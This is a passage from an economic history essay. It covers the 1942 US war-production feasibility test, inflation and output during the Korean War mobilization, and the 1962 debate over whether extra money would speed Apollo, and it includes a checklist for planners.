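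At the committee's meeting on October 8, Kuznets proposed $75 billion for 1943, against an objective of $97 billion that included work carried over from 1942. The cut could not be spread evenly, because the government wanted to protect aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies, which together took $49 billion. Everything else would have to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion. Kuznets suggested either cutting the objectives openly or scheduling deliveries with a three-month lag, which he thought would have much the same effect and meet less resistance.

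The War Production Board resolved on October 13 that the program could not be achieved. Six days later Nelson told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, in a memorandum that capacity was roughly $75 billion, while stated military requirements were about $92 billion. He proposed moving part of the program into 1944 and asked the chiefs which part could wait with the least damage to the war. On November 26 the chiefs returned a revised program of $80.1 billion, down from $92.9 billion.

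| Part of the 1943 program | Change ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Ground army | −3.9 |
| Aircraft | −3.7 |
| Navy | −3.0 |
| Lend-lease aid in the Army's program | −2.0 |
| Direct military construction | −1.0 |
| Miscellaneous | +0.8 |
| Total | −12.8 |

Kuznets was pleased with the total but worried about where the cuts fell. The largest cuts were to the ground army's equipment, which was comparatively easy to make. The aircraft program still required three times as many planes as in 1942 and almost four times the weight. The chiefs had increased merchant shipbuilding, which had to reach an annual rate of 24 million tons by December 1943. The overall program was still about $5 billion above the economists' ceiling, and the committee decided to wait for detailed schedules before judging it again.

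In December Searls reported that, after months of delay, most of the plant expansions the committee had wanted to stop in March were too far advanced to be worth stopping.

### How accurate was the test?

Output in later years supports the economists' main conclusion. The March 1942 objectives for 1943 included $95.2 billion of munitions, excluding construction. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) puts 1944 munitions output at $61.3 billion. Monthly output passed $5 billion only in the summer of 1943, so the 1943 total was probably even lower. The two figures may use different price bases, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of a third.

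The economists' own ceiling of $75 billion for 1943 may have been too high. It covered munitions, new plant and war construction together. If munitions came to no more than in 1944, plant and construction would have had to make up about $14 billion. The March plan included nearly $15 billion for them, but the government sharply reduced new factory projects after the middle of 1942. The March figure of $60 billion looks closer to what was feasible for munitions alone, and is probably too low for the whole program.

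The aircraft estimates were also optimistic. The committee thought 105,000 to 110,000 planes a reasonable target for 1943, well below the president's 125,000. Even in 1944 the country built only about 96,000, according to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996). Plane counts understate what factories achieved, because they were building more heavy bombers. Blaisdell and May had already questioned setting targets by number instead of weight.

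Forecasts of total output, by contrast, were too low. Gropman reports that gross national product grew 52 percent between 1939 and 1944, apparently after allowing for inflation. Applying that growth to the 1939 figure that Crum and colleagues used gives about $136 billion for 1944 in 1940 prices, which is 5 to 9 percent above their forecast of $125–130 billion. They had expected output to peak in 1942 or 1943 and then decline slowly as workers tired and machines wore out.

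Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew how large the reserve of labor was. Estimates of unemployment in the spring of 1940 ranged from 8 million to 11.5 million. At $5 billion of output per million workers, that gap meant a difference of $17.5 billion in output, nearly a fifth of the whole economy in 1940. The uncertainty was smaller by the start of 1942, when Crum and colleagues counted 4 million unemployed, though Gropman gives 5 million for the end of 1941. The reserve of people outside the labor force was even harder to estimate. Of the 84.1 million people of working age who were able to work, 50.5 million were in the labor force, and Crum and colleagues admitted that there was no rational method of estimating how many of the others a crisis would bring in.

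The civilian minimum was as much a political choice as a measurement. In December 1942 Kuznets told the committee that civilians had consumed almost as much that year as in 1941, and that officials were reluctant to decide what was essential. Gropman notes that consumer spending rose during the war, as it did in no other country at war. A government willing to cut civilian consumption more could have set a higher military ceiling, so Kuznets's test measured how much output could go to the military at a living standard Americans would accept.

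The national totals hid shortages of particular parts, as Searls had feared. In the autumn the committee compared aluminum supply with requirements and found a 14 percent shortage for 1943. But plane makers needed rods, bars, forgings and extrusions (long shapes made by pushing metal through a die), and the capacity to make these had been about 20 percent below the capacity to make raw aluminum since at least mid-September. The plants that would close that gap were waiting for heavy machines. Blaisdell added that annual figures make supply look even across the year, when much of the new supply may arrive only in the last quarter.

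The test also missed problems unrelated to capacity, since a production line can stop for lack of a valve even when the economy has enough of everything for the year. In November 1942 munitions production was behind schedule, and Nathan reported that material shortages were not the cause. He blamed poor scheduling, which let some factories produce far ahead of need while others fell behind.

Munitions output in 1944 may understate what the economy could produce. By then, according to the War Production Board, the country had largely solved its problems with materials and factories, and the armed forces were cutting some contracts. Only labor was still tight, mostly in particular skills and places. Demand was therefore part of what limited output. No one can know how much the original 1942 program would have yielded, because the government cut it in response to the forecast.

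The evidence is strong enough to conclude that the 1943 objectives were impossible, but not to say whether the true ceiling was $65 billion or $80 billion. The program was 84 percent above the estimated ceiling, so it would have been impossible even if the estimate was off by a third. By December the excess was down to about $5 billion, which was within the likely error of the method, so Somervell's complaint about unreliable data would have been a stronger objection then.

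### Did the economists change the course of the war?

Lacey, a retired infantry officer who teaches strategy at the Marine War College, makes the largest claim. He argues that the dispute was really about whether American industry could equip an invasion of Western Europe in 1943. Somervell and General George Marshall, who led the Army, thought it could. In his account, Kuznets and Nathan showed that the goals for 1942 would not be met until 1943, so the invasion had to wait until at least 1944, and Marshall reluctantly agreed. Lacey supports this with reprinted memoranda and minutes from the dispute. The Hoover Institution's reviewer admires the book but calls its subtitle, *How U.S. Economists Won World War II*, hyperbole.

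The timing fits, since the chiefs cut the 1943 program a few weeks after Nelson's memorandum. But on October 8 the Planning Committee adopted a recommendation that the War Production Board set the limits of production and press for a smaller ground army. The recommendation did not set an invasion date.

The committee's records also indicate that a shortage of ships would have restricted an invasion in 1943 even if every tank had arrived on time. In December 1942 two of its staff, Raymond Goldsmith and James Newman, estimated that the available ships could most likely carry and supply 1.5 million more men during 1943, for a total of almost 2.5 million abroad by the end of the year. The Army planned to have 7.8 million men in all, and Goldsmith and Newman calculated that 2.7 million of them would be neither fighting nor producing anything. In early 1943 the Allies were also still fighting in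 North Africa and preparing to land in Sicily. Weak production may have been one reason for the later date, but to show that it was decisive, Lacey would need evidence that the chiefs would otherwise have chosen 1943.

Using War Production Board documents, Edelstein (2001) argues more narrowly in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* that Kuznets and Nathan had an immediate effect on war spending in 1942 and 1943. He also argues that the living-standard limit they identified shaped the American war economy until the end of the war. He attributes the size of the forces not only to the economists but also to the nature of the threat, a heavy reliance on machines in combat, the need to supply allies, and how much the public would bear.

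Edelstein's version is easier to reconcile with the committee's records, though the effect is still hard to isolate. Shortages would have held 1943 output to about the same level whatever the chiefs had decided. The economists let the chiefs choose what to postpone before shortages of copper and machine tools forced the delays. The benefit depends on how much steel and labor would otherwise have gone into unfinished weapons, and nobody has a good figure for that. The economists' influence was also limited. They first gave warning in March, but the cut came in November, when the plants they had wanted to stop were nearly built.

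### A checklist for planners

The procedure below follows the 1942 method, with changes that answer its known weaknesses.

1. List every claim on the economy for each year, including money that the legislature has voted and agencies have not yet obligated. Add any work carried over from the year before. Put everything in the prices of one base year.
2. Forecast total output from the number of extra workers and the output each is likely to add. Give a low and a high figure, and say what would have to be true for the high one.
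3. Subtract the program's own payroll, then civilian consumption, public services and the upkeep of existing plant. Have elected leaders approve the civilian minimum, and recalculate the ceiling for a stricter and a looser one.
4. Divide the program by the ceiling. If it is above even the highest ceiling, cut or defer it. If it falls between the low and high ceilings, the national totals cannot settle the question and the next two steps must.
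5. Plot the path month by month. Work out what the rate must be at the end of the year to meet the annual total, and compare it with the fastest growth that suppliers have so far achieved.
6. Convert the program into physical quantities of the scarcest inputs, quarter by quarter. Count them in the form in which factories use them, such as forgings instead of aluminum. Trace each one back to its own suppliers, as the committee did from TNT to gasoline.
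7. Take the lowest ceiling found in steps 4 to 6. Set aside the items that the government will not reduce, and calculate how far the rest must fall. If the answer is implausible, reopen the protected list.
8. Decide first on new plants that will finish too late to help, because they use up scarce materials immediately and become harder to cancel every month.
9. Give the people who set strategy the size of the cut and let them choose its contents. Make sure that the same body can see every agency's orders.
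10. Repeat the test every quarter, as Kuznets advised. Keep the old forecasts beside actual deliveries, so that the next estimate of labor, civilian needs and output per worker starts from a known error.

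## Telling price rises from extra output: the Korean War buildup

The planners of 1942 had to rely on forecasts. Prices signal a supply ceiling more quickly, because price indexes come out every month, but they can also be very misleading, as they were during the Korean War.

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By January 1951 American wholesale prices had risen 14.5 percent and consumer prices 6.6 percent, yet the government had received few extra weapons. Around that time *Life* magazine ran an article titled "What Mobilization?" with photos of an empty factory floor, as Bell and Crane (2020) recall in *Korean War Economic Mobilization Is More Relevant to the Current Pandemic*. Defense spending then almost doubled during 1951, while wholesale prices drifted down from March. Prices alone were therefore a misleading measure of the strain on industry, since they rose sharply when the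 arms program had barely begun and wholesale prices fell when it was short of metals.

### The sequence from 1950 to 1952

The table's columns for government spending and the government's balance come from Hickman's study of the episode for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They cover federal, state and local government, in current dollars, not seasonally adjusted. Most of the other figures come from two reports by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, *The Economic Situation at Midyear 1951* (1951) and *The Annual Economic Review* (1952). Security spending covers the armed forces, foreign aid, atomic energy and stockpiles, and is given at an annual rate in 1951 prices.

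| Quarter | Government spending ($bn) | Government balance ($bn) | Security spending ($bn a year) | Wholesale prices since June 1950 | Consumer prices since June 1950 | Real output since Q2 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 Q2 | 15.3 | +0.4 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1950 Q3 | 13.8 | +4.4 | – | – | – | – |
| 1950 Q4 | 15.7 | +2.7 | 24 | – | – | +4–5% |
| 1951 Q1 | 16.8 | +9.0 | about 30 | +17% (March) | +6.6% (January) | – |
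| 1951 Q2 | 19.6 | +0.7 | 36 | +15.5% (June) | +9% (May) | +10% |
| 1951 Q3 | 20.9 | −0.4 | about 42 | – | – | – |
| 1951 Q4 | 22.2 | −2.0 | 45 | +13% | +11% | +10% |
| 1952 Q1 | 22.0 | +4.7 | – | – | – | – |
| 1952 Q2 | 24.0 | −2.5 | – | – | – | +13% |
| 1952 Q3 | 23.7 | −1.3 | – | – | – | – |
| 1952 Q4 | 24.7 | −3.2 | – | – | – | – |

The consumer price figures are approximate because the two reports differ slightly on the rise up to January 1951. The last output figure comes from Truman's July 1952 midyear report (Truman Library, 1952). Wholesale prices fell further during 1952, and consumer prices rose only modestly.

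The government committed money much faster than it paid it out. In the fiscal year that ended in June 1951, it obligated $48 billion for its own forces and for military aid to allies, but paid out only about $20 billion for them. At the end of that June, the military had about $32 billion of orders outstanding and was adding about $4 billion a month, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, while it received roughly $1.5 billion a month of goods and construction.

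The country also had little slack. The civilian unemployment rate was only 5 percent when the war began and 3 percent by early 1951. In the spring of 1940, before the previous buildup, it was 15 percent.

### Hickman's explanation

A mobilization can raise total spending in several ways. The government spends more, firms invest to fill its orders, and the people they pay have more income to spend. Households and firms may also buy more because their expectations change, even if their incomes don't. Hickman checked each of these against the quarterly accounts and concluded that changed expectations drove prices up in the first nine months.

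The timing of government spending does not match the price rises. Seasonally adjusted spending was no higher in the third quarter of 1950 than in the second, and the government's surplus grew sharply. Adjusted for prices, federal purchases were lower in 1950 than in 1949. Government spending began to rise in the fourth quarter, but wholesale prices rose only slightly in October and November. Prices next surged in December, when consumers rushed to the shops again.

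Rising incomes don't explain the buying either. *The First Nine Months* (Hickman 1955) shows that retail sales jumped 9 percent in July 1950, while personal income grew 2 percent. In the third quarter, consumer spending rose by $14.1 billion at an annual rate, while income after tax rose by $8.0 billion. In the first quarter of 1951, the figures were $10.6 billion and $2.3 billion. People covered the difference by saving less and borrowing more.

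The pattern of buying fits a fear of shortages. Sales stayed high in July and August 1950, then fell from September to November as United Nations forces advanced north. They rose again after China entered the war and those forces began to retreat. Shoppers concentrated on durable goods, which had been scarcest in the Second World War. Sales at appliance and radio stores rose from 1.5 percent of disposable income in the second quarter of 1950 to 2.0 percent in the third. Spending on services, which people cannot stockpile, rose in line with income.

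The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the extra retail sales from the rush in July and August came to less than 2 percent of the year's total. They still had a great effect on prices because demand was already high and firms were rushing to buy too. Manufacturers' new orders rose 16 percent in July alone.

In 1951 the process reversed. Households had already bought their cars and refrigerators, and many had run down their savings. Hickman (1955), in *The Deflationary Phase*, reports that retail sales fell 7 percent between January and May while retailers' stocks grew 11 percent. Individuals' liquid saving, such as bank deposits, rose from $1.5 billion in 1950 to $13 billion in 1951. Retailers and wholesalers cut their orders, which freed labor and materials as the defense program came to need them.

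The constant-price accounts in Hickman's *Postscript* (1955) make it possible to see how much of the buildup came from new output.

| $ billion, 1939 prices | 1950 | 1951 | 1952 | 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 156.2 | 167.0 | 172.0 | 178.6 |
| Federal purchases | 10.8 | 18.9 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| Consumer spending | 108.9 | 108.5 | 111.4 | 115.9 |
| – of which durable goods | 15.5 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 14.4 |
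| Additions to business stocks | 3.8 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Federal purchases grew by $8.1 billion in 1951 and total output by $10.8 billion, so in principle new output could have covered the whole increase. In 1952 federal purchases rose $5.6 billion and output only $5.0 billion. The government's larger share came mostly from businesses adding to their inventories more slowly, a fairly painless kind of displacement. Buyers of durable goods also gave up some purchases, though Hickman thinks consumers cut back largely by choice.

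### What the data cannot show

Hickman admits that the movements of sales, stocks and orders do not show whether firms bought ahead for the same reasons as households or were only restocking shelves that the rush had emptied. He nevertheless considers it virtually certain that firms shared consumers' expectations. He also could not estimate how much the credit controls of autumn 1950 contributed to the lull in sales, although he notes that sales of nondurable goods, which the controls can hardly have affected, fell as well.

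Hickman calls the reasons for the change of mood in early 1951 "somewhat obscure." Retail sales began to fall immediately after the government froze prices on January 26. But the Federal Reserve's consumer survey, which ran in January and February, found no difference in price expectations between people interviewed before and after the freeze. About seven in ten expected prices to go up. About half said it was a bad time to buy durable goods, mainly because prices were too high. Hickman reconciles these answers by supposing that people expected prices to rise only slowly, so that waiting would cost them little. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask how large a rise they expected. He gives more weight to the full shelves that shoppers could see.

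The inventory figures were also revised later. In July 1951 the Council of Economic Advisers believed that businesses outside farming had run down their stocks at a rate of $1.8 billion a year in the third quarter of 1950. In the later data that Hickman used, stocks grew at a rate of $4.5 billion a year. The revision doesn't affect the comparison of retail sales with income, but it makes any precise account of firms' behavior in those months doubtful.

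### Did procurement cause the inflation?

Nearly all of the price rise came before military procurement payments grew much, so those payments can't have caused the inflation that people often blame on procurement. But payments lag behind defense work, as Hickman found, and as Briganti and Sellemi found for later decades. The opposing view is that procurement still caused the inflation, because orders and announcements set off the buying long before the Treasury paid anyone.

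The Council of Economic Advisers wrote that firms feel the effect of procurement as soon as the government places contracts, and even earlier. Between May 1950 and May 1951, manufacturers' stocks of materials and half-finished goods, where work on undelivered weapons would appear, rose 43 percent, while their stocks of finished goods rose 14 percent. Most of the growth in materials and half-finished goods came in the second half of 1950. Spending on new plant and equipment also rose, from an annual rate of $17.3 billion in the spring of 1950 to $23.3 billion by the end of the year.

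Military orders can't explain why households rushed to buy refrigerators, however. In the autumn of 1950, shoppers relaxed because the war was going well, even though the military program was growing. If orders had driven prices, prices should have kept climbing through mid-1951, when the military was ordering goods almost three times as fast as it received them. Wholesale prices fell instead. Even the council thought business spending was running "far ahead of primary defense activity."

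The effect of announcements is harder to separate from Hickman's explanation. Congress debated price controls and rationing in July and August 1950, and Truman declared a national emergency on December 15. Shoppers who feared rationing were reacting to expected government action as well as to the fighting. Bad news from Korea and news about mobilization also arrived in the same weeks, so their effects can't be separated in monthly or quarterly data.

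Better evidence would be monthly contract awards by industry, compared with each industry's prices, stocks and new orders. If awards drove the buying, prices, stocks and orders should have moved earliest and most in industries with large awards, and within each industry, firms with contracts should have stocked up more than firms without them. For households, better evidence would be repeated surveys asking why people were buying, conducted before and after each announcement.

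A crude version of the industry test compares wholesale prices across industries. Up to the freeze, they rose 30 percent for textiles and 29 percent for hides and leather, but only 9 percent for metals, which the arms program needed most. This counts against orders as the main cause, but only weakly, since armies also buy uniforms and boots and the government was buying materials for a strategic stockpile. Payments probably caused very little of the early inflation. Orders may account for a fair part of what firms bought, and fear of shortages for most of what households bought.

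### The policies that restrained demand

The government acted early, but it took nine months to assemble all the main measures.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| July 19, 1950 | Tighter terms on government-backed mortgages, extended to other mortgages in October |
| August 1950 | The Federal Reserve raises the rate at which it lends to banks |
| September 8, 1950 | The Defense Production Act authorizes price and wage controls and rationing |
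| September 18, 1950 | Limits on consumer credit, tightened on October 16 |
| Second half of 1950 | Congress raises taxes on incomes, then adds a tax on excess profits |
| January–February 1951 | Banks must hold larger reserves, and buyers of shares must put up more cash |
| January 26, 1951 | A general freeze on prices and wages |
| March 4, 1951 | The Federal Reserve and the Treasury announce their accord |
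| October 1951 | A further tax act, with higher rates on wages and on many goods from November 1 |

The accord ended an arrangement under which banks could sell long-term government bonds to the Federal Reserve without risk of loss. Each sale gave them new reserves to lend, which undercut the other credit measures. Bank loans grew $7.5 billion in the second half of 1950 despite the new restrictions, and they grew more than twice as fast in the nine months before the end of March 1951 as in the nine months after.

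The accord may have helped to keep prices calm, but it came too late to have started the calm, since wholesale prices leveled off in mid-February. The large tax surplus of early 1951 coincided with the second buying wave and did not stop it, and the government ran a deficit during most of the calm that followed. Hickman therefore treats policy as a secondary cause. He argues that higher taxes and limits on private investment slowed the growth of incomes, which made it easier for consumers to keep saving.

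The freeze probably did more than the survey suggests, since it came between the fastest price rises and the stable period. But it can't fully explain the stability, because a ceiling only stops prices from rising, and many fell below it. An index of 28 basic commodities fell 11.8 percent between the freeze and the end of June. Demand had weakened, or buyers would have bid those prices back up to the legal limit.

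### Where prices pointed the wrong way

Metal prices, by contrast, stayed at about the legal ceiling in the spring of 1951, while the steel industry ran at capacity. The Council of Economic Advisers listed steel, copper, lead, zinc, aluminum and tin as the main raw-material bottlenecks, and the government restricted their use. Carmakers and appliance makers had to cut production, partly because they couldn't get enough metal. Textile prices had risen three times as much as metal prices, yet by that spring textile mills were cutting output because they couldn't sell enough.

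The same thing had happened ten years earlier. *The Expansion of 1940–1941* (Hickman, 1955) reports that wholesale prices of metals rose only 5.7 percent during 1941, against 15.8 percent for all commodities and 32.3 percent for farm products. Metals were scarce, but officials had persuaded producers to hold their prices down, while the government was raising farm prices to encourage production.

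A price is therefore only useful beside two other facts: what is happening to output, and whether orders or unsold goods are piling up.

| Price | Output | Orders and stocks | Likely meaning | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Orders growing | Demand is ahead of supply, but supply still responds | Manufacturing, second half of 1950 |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Little in stock | Buyers are competing for a fixed supply | Beef, first half of 1951 |
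| Stuck at a legal ceiling | At capacity | Orders waiting | A shortage that the price hides | Steel, 1951 |
| Flat or falling | Falling | Unsold goods piling up | Demand has gone | Textiles, 1951 |

Metals in 1951 are the most important case for a government that needs to build up quickly. Once officials control prices, the price index stops measuring scarcity in the goods the program needs, so analysts have to rely on lead times, order backlogs and the share of capacity in use.

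### Splitting a spending rise into price and quantity

Since spending is price times quantity, anyone who knows how much two of the three have changed can find the change in the other.

The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the dollar value of American goods imports, mostly materials such as wool, rubber and tin, was 55 percent higher in the first half of 1951 than a year earlier, while their quantity was 15 percent higher. Prices therefore rose about 35 percent (1.55 / 1.15 = 1.35). For every $100 importers had paid a year earlier, they now paid $155. The new quantity would have cost $115 at the old prices, so $15 of the extra $55 bought more goods and $40 went to higher prices.

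The same report gives security spending in both current and constant prices, so price rises can be separated from extra output. Between the second and fourth quarters of 1950, the annual rate of spending rose from $16.3 billion to $23 billion in current prices, and from $18.1 billion to $23.6 billion in constant prices. Spending therefore rose 41 percent, while the quantity of goods and services bought rose 30 percent and prices rose about 8 percent. The two series may not cover the same items, so this is a rough estimate.

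| | Spending | Prices | Quantity | Share of the extra money that bought more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security programs, Q2 to Q4 1950 | +41% | +8% | +30% | 74% |
| Exports, first half of 1950 to first half of 1951 | +50% | +17% | +28% | 56% |
| Construction, same period | +20% | +12% | +7% | 36% |
| Imports, same period | +55% | +35% | +15% | 27% |

Price rises eroded security spending much less than spending on imports, partly because much of the early increase in security spending went to soldiers' pay, which doesn't follow commodity markets. Weapons makers would have faced higher material costs later, as they began production.

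In the one-market model, a 15 percent rise in quantity at 35 percent higher prices implies a supply elasticity of about 0.47. That may overstate how much world supply responded to price. Some Western European countries were running down their stocks of raw materials in 1950 while American firms were building theirs up, so part of the extra 15 percent came from other buyers.

Weapons spending is harder to split into price and output, because designs change. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a tank used to cost $200,000 and a new model costs $300,000, including $60,000 for equipment the old one lacked. A tank like the old one would now cost $240,000, so the price has risen 20 percent. The remaining increase, from $240,000 to $300,000, counts as 25 percent more output per tank. An analyst who compared only the cost per tank would report 50 percent inflation. This was a real problem in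 1951, when the council found that new military equipment was generally much more complicated than that of the Second World War.

### Late deliveries and the stretch-out

By the middle of 1951, production had replaced inflation as the difficulty. In his January budget, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Truman planned $48.9 billion of military and international spending for fiscal 1952, up 90 percent in a year. In July the Council of Economic Advisers published a schedule under which spending on the whole security program would reach an annual rate of $52 billion by the fourth quarter of 1951 and $64 billion by the second quarter of 1952.

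The Council of Economic Advisers put the actual rate for the fourth quarter at $45 billion. That was 13 percent below schedule, but because the program had started from $35.7 billion, it achieved only 57 percent of the planned increase. Some of the shortfall may come from definitions. The schedule counted goods when the military received them, and the council expected deliveries to exceed payments by about $4 billion over the fiscal year. If the $45 billion figure counts payments, deliveries could have fallen short by nearer $3 billion than $7 billion.

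The gap then widened. Security programs were scheduled to take about 19 percent of national output by the spring of 1952, but according to Hickman, they took 14.1 percent in 1952 as a whole and again in 1953.

Part of the delay came from the shift to harder work. In the first half of 1951 the armed forces could spend quickly on pay and clothing for new recruits. After that, growth in spending had to come from aircraft, tanks and construction. Deliveries of ammunition, small weapons and vehicles rose enormously during 1951, but aircraft, which made up about a quarter of the military production program, rose much less. Makers of specialized equipment struggled to get components, and machine tools were short, as they had been in the Second World War. The services also kept changing designs, because the government was preparing for years of tension and did not want to fill its depots with aircraft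 that would soon be out of date. Freezing a design and producing it in volume makes more sense in a war with a known enemy and an urgent date.

The government also chose to slow the buildup. In his January 1952 budget message, published by the Truman Library, Truman described a buildup at a pace "within our present economic capacity" and hoped that spending could fall after fiscal 1954. This plan to deliver weapons to the military over a longer period became known as the stretch-out. TIME reported that because of it, fiscal 1952 spending was below estimates by $840 million for the military and $1.8 billion for military aid to foreign countries.

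It is hard to say how much of the stretch-out was a choice. The economy as a whole could probably have carried the original schedule. The council had noted that the planned increase for the year was about $30 billion, compared with $75 billion, in the same prices, in the first year of American participation in the Second World War. In late 1951 more than 100,000 people were out of work in Detroit, where metal restrictions and weaker demand had cut car production. But spare car workers could not supply missing aircraft components, and with tens of billions of dollars of orders already outstanding, more money would mainly have lengthened the backlog. A slower official schedule also makes late deliveries look on time, so an analyst should measure them against the schedule the government published before the delays began.

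## Finding out whether more money would save time: Apollo in 1962 and 1963

The late aircraft deliveries of 1951 showed that the arms program was behind schedule, but not that another billion dollars would have delivered any of the aircraft sooner. Managers who ask for a bigger budget for a late project usually assume that more money would speed it up. They can check this by asking which date would change, and by how many months, if the budget rose by a given sum.

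In a conversation he taped in November 1962, President Kennedy asked whether more money would speed up Apollo, the program to land Americans on the Moon by the end of the decade. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, said the landing would slip by about six months unless he got some $400 million more. James Webb, NASA's administrator, doubted that the money would save much time.

### The marginal test

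The test compares two complete schedules for the same project, one at the present budget and one with the extra money.

1. State the sum, the date when it would arrive, and the finishing date in each schedule.
2. List what the sum would buy, and when work on each item could start.
3. Find the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date, and check whether the purchases shorten that chain.
4. Compare spending in every later year as well, because money spent now may replace money spent later.
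5. Put odds on both dates.

Many claims fail at the third step. A Moon project needs a rocket, a spacecraft and a lander, and it can't fly until the last of them is ready. Engineers call the item that sets the finishing date the pacing item. Suppose the rocket needs 50 months, the spacecraft 52 and the lander 60 (the figures are invented). Spending that takes six months off the rocket saves the project no time, although the rocket's manager can truthfully say that the money sped up his work. If the same money takes twelve months off the lander, the project finishes eight months earlier, because the spacecraft is then the last to be ready. NASA planned with PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), which maps each task and the tasks that must come before it.

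### Short of money with $2 billion unpaid

Holmes's complaint seems odd given NASA's accounts. Congress appropriated $3.67 billion for fiscal 1963 (July 1962 to June 1963), but NASA paid out only $2.55 billion. The figures below come from Levine (1982), *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*.

| Fiscal year | Appropriated ($m) | Obligated ($m) | Paid out ($m) | Paid out as share of appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
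| 1961 | 964 | 908 | 744 | 77% |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 1,692 | 1,257 | 69% |
| 1963 | 3,674 | 3,448 | 2,552 | 69% |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 4,865 | 4,171 | 82% |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 5,501 | 5,093 | 97% |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 5,351 | 5,933 | 115% |

At the end of fiscal 1963, NASA had not yet spent about $2.2 billion of the money appropriated to it since 1959. About $1.7 billion of that was already under contract, so at most $500 million was uncommitted. A manager needs uncommitted budget authority to sign a contract for new work, however much the agency still has to pay on old contracts. NASA obligated an amount equal to 94 percent of its 1963 appropriation within the year. Holmes could therefore be short of money while the agency's cash payments were far below its budget.

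The gap between NASA's appropriations and its payments looks like ordinary lead time. The appropriation roughly doubled in both 1962 and 1963, and the share paid out stayed at 69 percent. If contractors had been unable to handle the second doubling, that share should have fallen. When the budget stopped growing, payments caught up, and in 1966 they exceeded the new appropriation.

A budget that is almost fully committed shows only that new contracts had to wait. Holmes needed the rest of the test to show that the Moon landing had to wait too.

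### What Holmes asked for

The shortage grew out of the design work. In November 1961 NASA chose North American Aviation to build Apollo's command and service modules, which would carry the crew to lunar orbit and back. By the following spring the company's cost estimate had risen substantially, according to NASA's *Background and Analysis*, a commentary on the Kennedy meeting. In May 1962 NASA's program offices estimated that the whole agency needed $425 million more than the White House had requested from Congress. That summer NASA decided that a small separate lander would take astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface. Holmes could now estimate the program's cost in detail, and he found that he was short of money for 1963.

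On October 9, Holmes asked Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, to request a supplemental appropriation. Seamans refused and said the existing funds should be enough for a 1967 landing, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the program's spacecraft. Holmes then tried to get the money from other NASA programs, including space science, but Webb refused. Holmes complained to reporters and members of Congress, and told Kennedy that more money could speed up the schedule.

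Kennedy asked what an earlier landing would cost. Webb's reply of October 29 (NASA 1962) gave costs for three target dates. The existing plan aimed at late 1967. An extra $427 million in fiscal 1963 would allow a target of mid-1967. A target of late 1966 would take about $900 million more in 1963 and $800 million more in 1964. Webb described only the last option as a crash effort.

He also listed what the $427 million would buy:

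- more work by the rocket contractors Chrysler, Boeing, North American and Douglas;
- spacecraft hardware that NASA had put off until fiscal 1964; and
- an earlier rendezvous flight, by nine months, in Gemini, the two-person spacecraft program that prepared the way for Apollo.

### The meeting of November 21

The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records Holmes showing Kennedy a chart that put the landing in May 1967 with the extra money and October 1967 without it. The difference is five months, though both men spoke of six. The others at the table had quite different views of what the same sum would achieve.

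| Official | What he expected the $427 million to do |
|---|---|
| Holmes | Move the landing target from October to May 1967 |
| Seamans | Let NASA schedule the landing six months earlier, without any guarantee; a crash program that hits trouble can take longer to sort out |
| Webb | Bring more of the learning into the early years and give some insurance against delay, but probably save little time |
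| Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator | Help only if nothing unexpected happened, which experience contradicted |

Dryden's evidence was Mercury, the one-person spacecraft that preceded Gemini. NASA had planned to finish it in 18 to 24 months but took 39. A structural fault in the Atlas rocket took six to eight months to fix, and a guidance failure forced NASA to blow up another rocket.

Webb's letter had offered mid-1967 as a target for the same sum, and in it he had warned Kennedy that the odds of meeting any date set so far ahead were no better than even. In the meeting he was saying when he expected the landing to happen. Holmes told Kennedy that his own job was to say how fast he could go for a given sum, and he thought the program was "money-limited right now on things we should be doing."

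Webb also disputed the dates from which the "slip" was measured. He said that Holmes and the heads of the field centers had gotten them by asking contractors how fast they could move if money were no limit, and that NASA had never approved them as its schedule.

### Why Webb refused

Some of Webb's reasons had nothing to do with industry's capacity. Congress could not pass a supplemental appropriation before March or April 1963, near the end of the fiscal year. To use the money in time, NASA would have had to start spending at once on the assumption that it would come. David Bell, the budget director, told Kennedy that this would require a finding that national security was at stake. If Congress then refused the money, or cut it by $100 million, NASA would have to disrupt a workforce spread across the country. Webb also feared losing the unanimous votes he usually got from the committees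 that oversaw NASA.

His other reasons concerned waste. NASA's contracts didn't fix the price, and contractors tended to propose more expensive designs as work went on. McDonnell, which built the Gemini spacecraft, wanted to spend $25 million a month, but Webb had allowed $16 million. Boeing offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Saturn rocket, where NASA had planned for 3,900. Webb thought the smaller number would do a better job. He said that accepting such offers across the program would raise the next year's budget from about $6 billion to $7 billion or $7.5 billion.

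At the meeting Kennedy also said that NASA's other programs could wait, and by Seamans's account he pressed for moving their money to the Moon landing. Webb (1962), in *James E. Webb’s Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962*, answered that the other flight projects and the university program together cost $400 million, the same amount Holmes lacked. Cancelling them would recover only a small part of that money, because NASA had already done much of the year's work. Webb also thought that the fiscal 1964 request mattered far more than a supplemental, and that a fight over the supplemental could damage that request.

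Seamans gave another reason in notes printed with the letter. He wrote that the agency's leaders didn't feel NASA could efficiently sustain still more growth. This is the closest any of them came to saying that NASA had reached its absorptive capacity. But Seamans published the notes in 2005 and misremembered the date of the meeting, so the notes are weaker evidence than the tape.

Kennedy added no money and left the schedule alone.

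### Were the contractors the bottleneck?

Contractors did most of Apollo's work, and their workforce on NASA programs grew about tenfold in five years, from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. The size of that workforce was therefore not a fixed limit. NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966.

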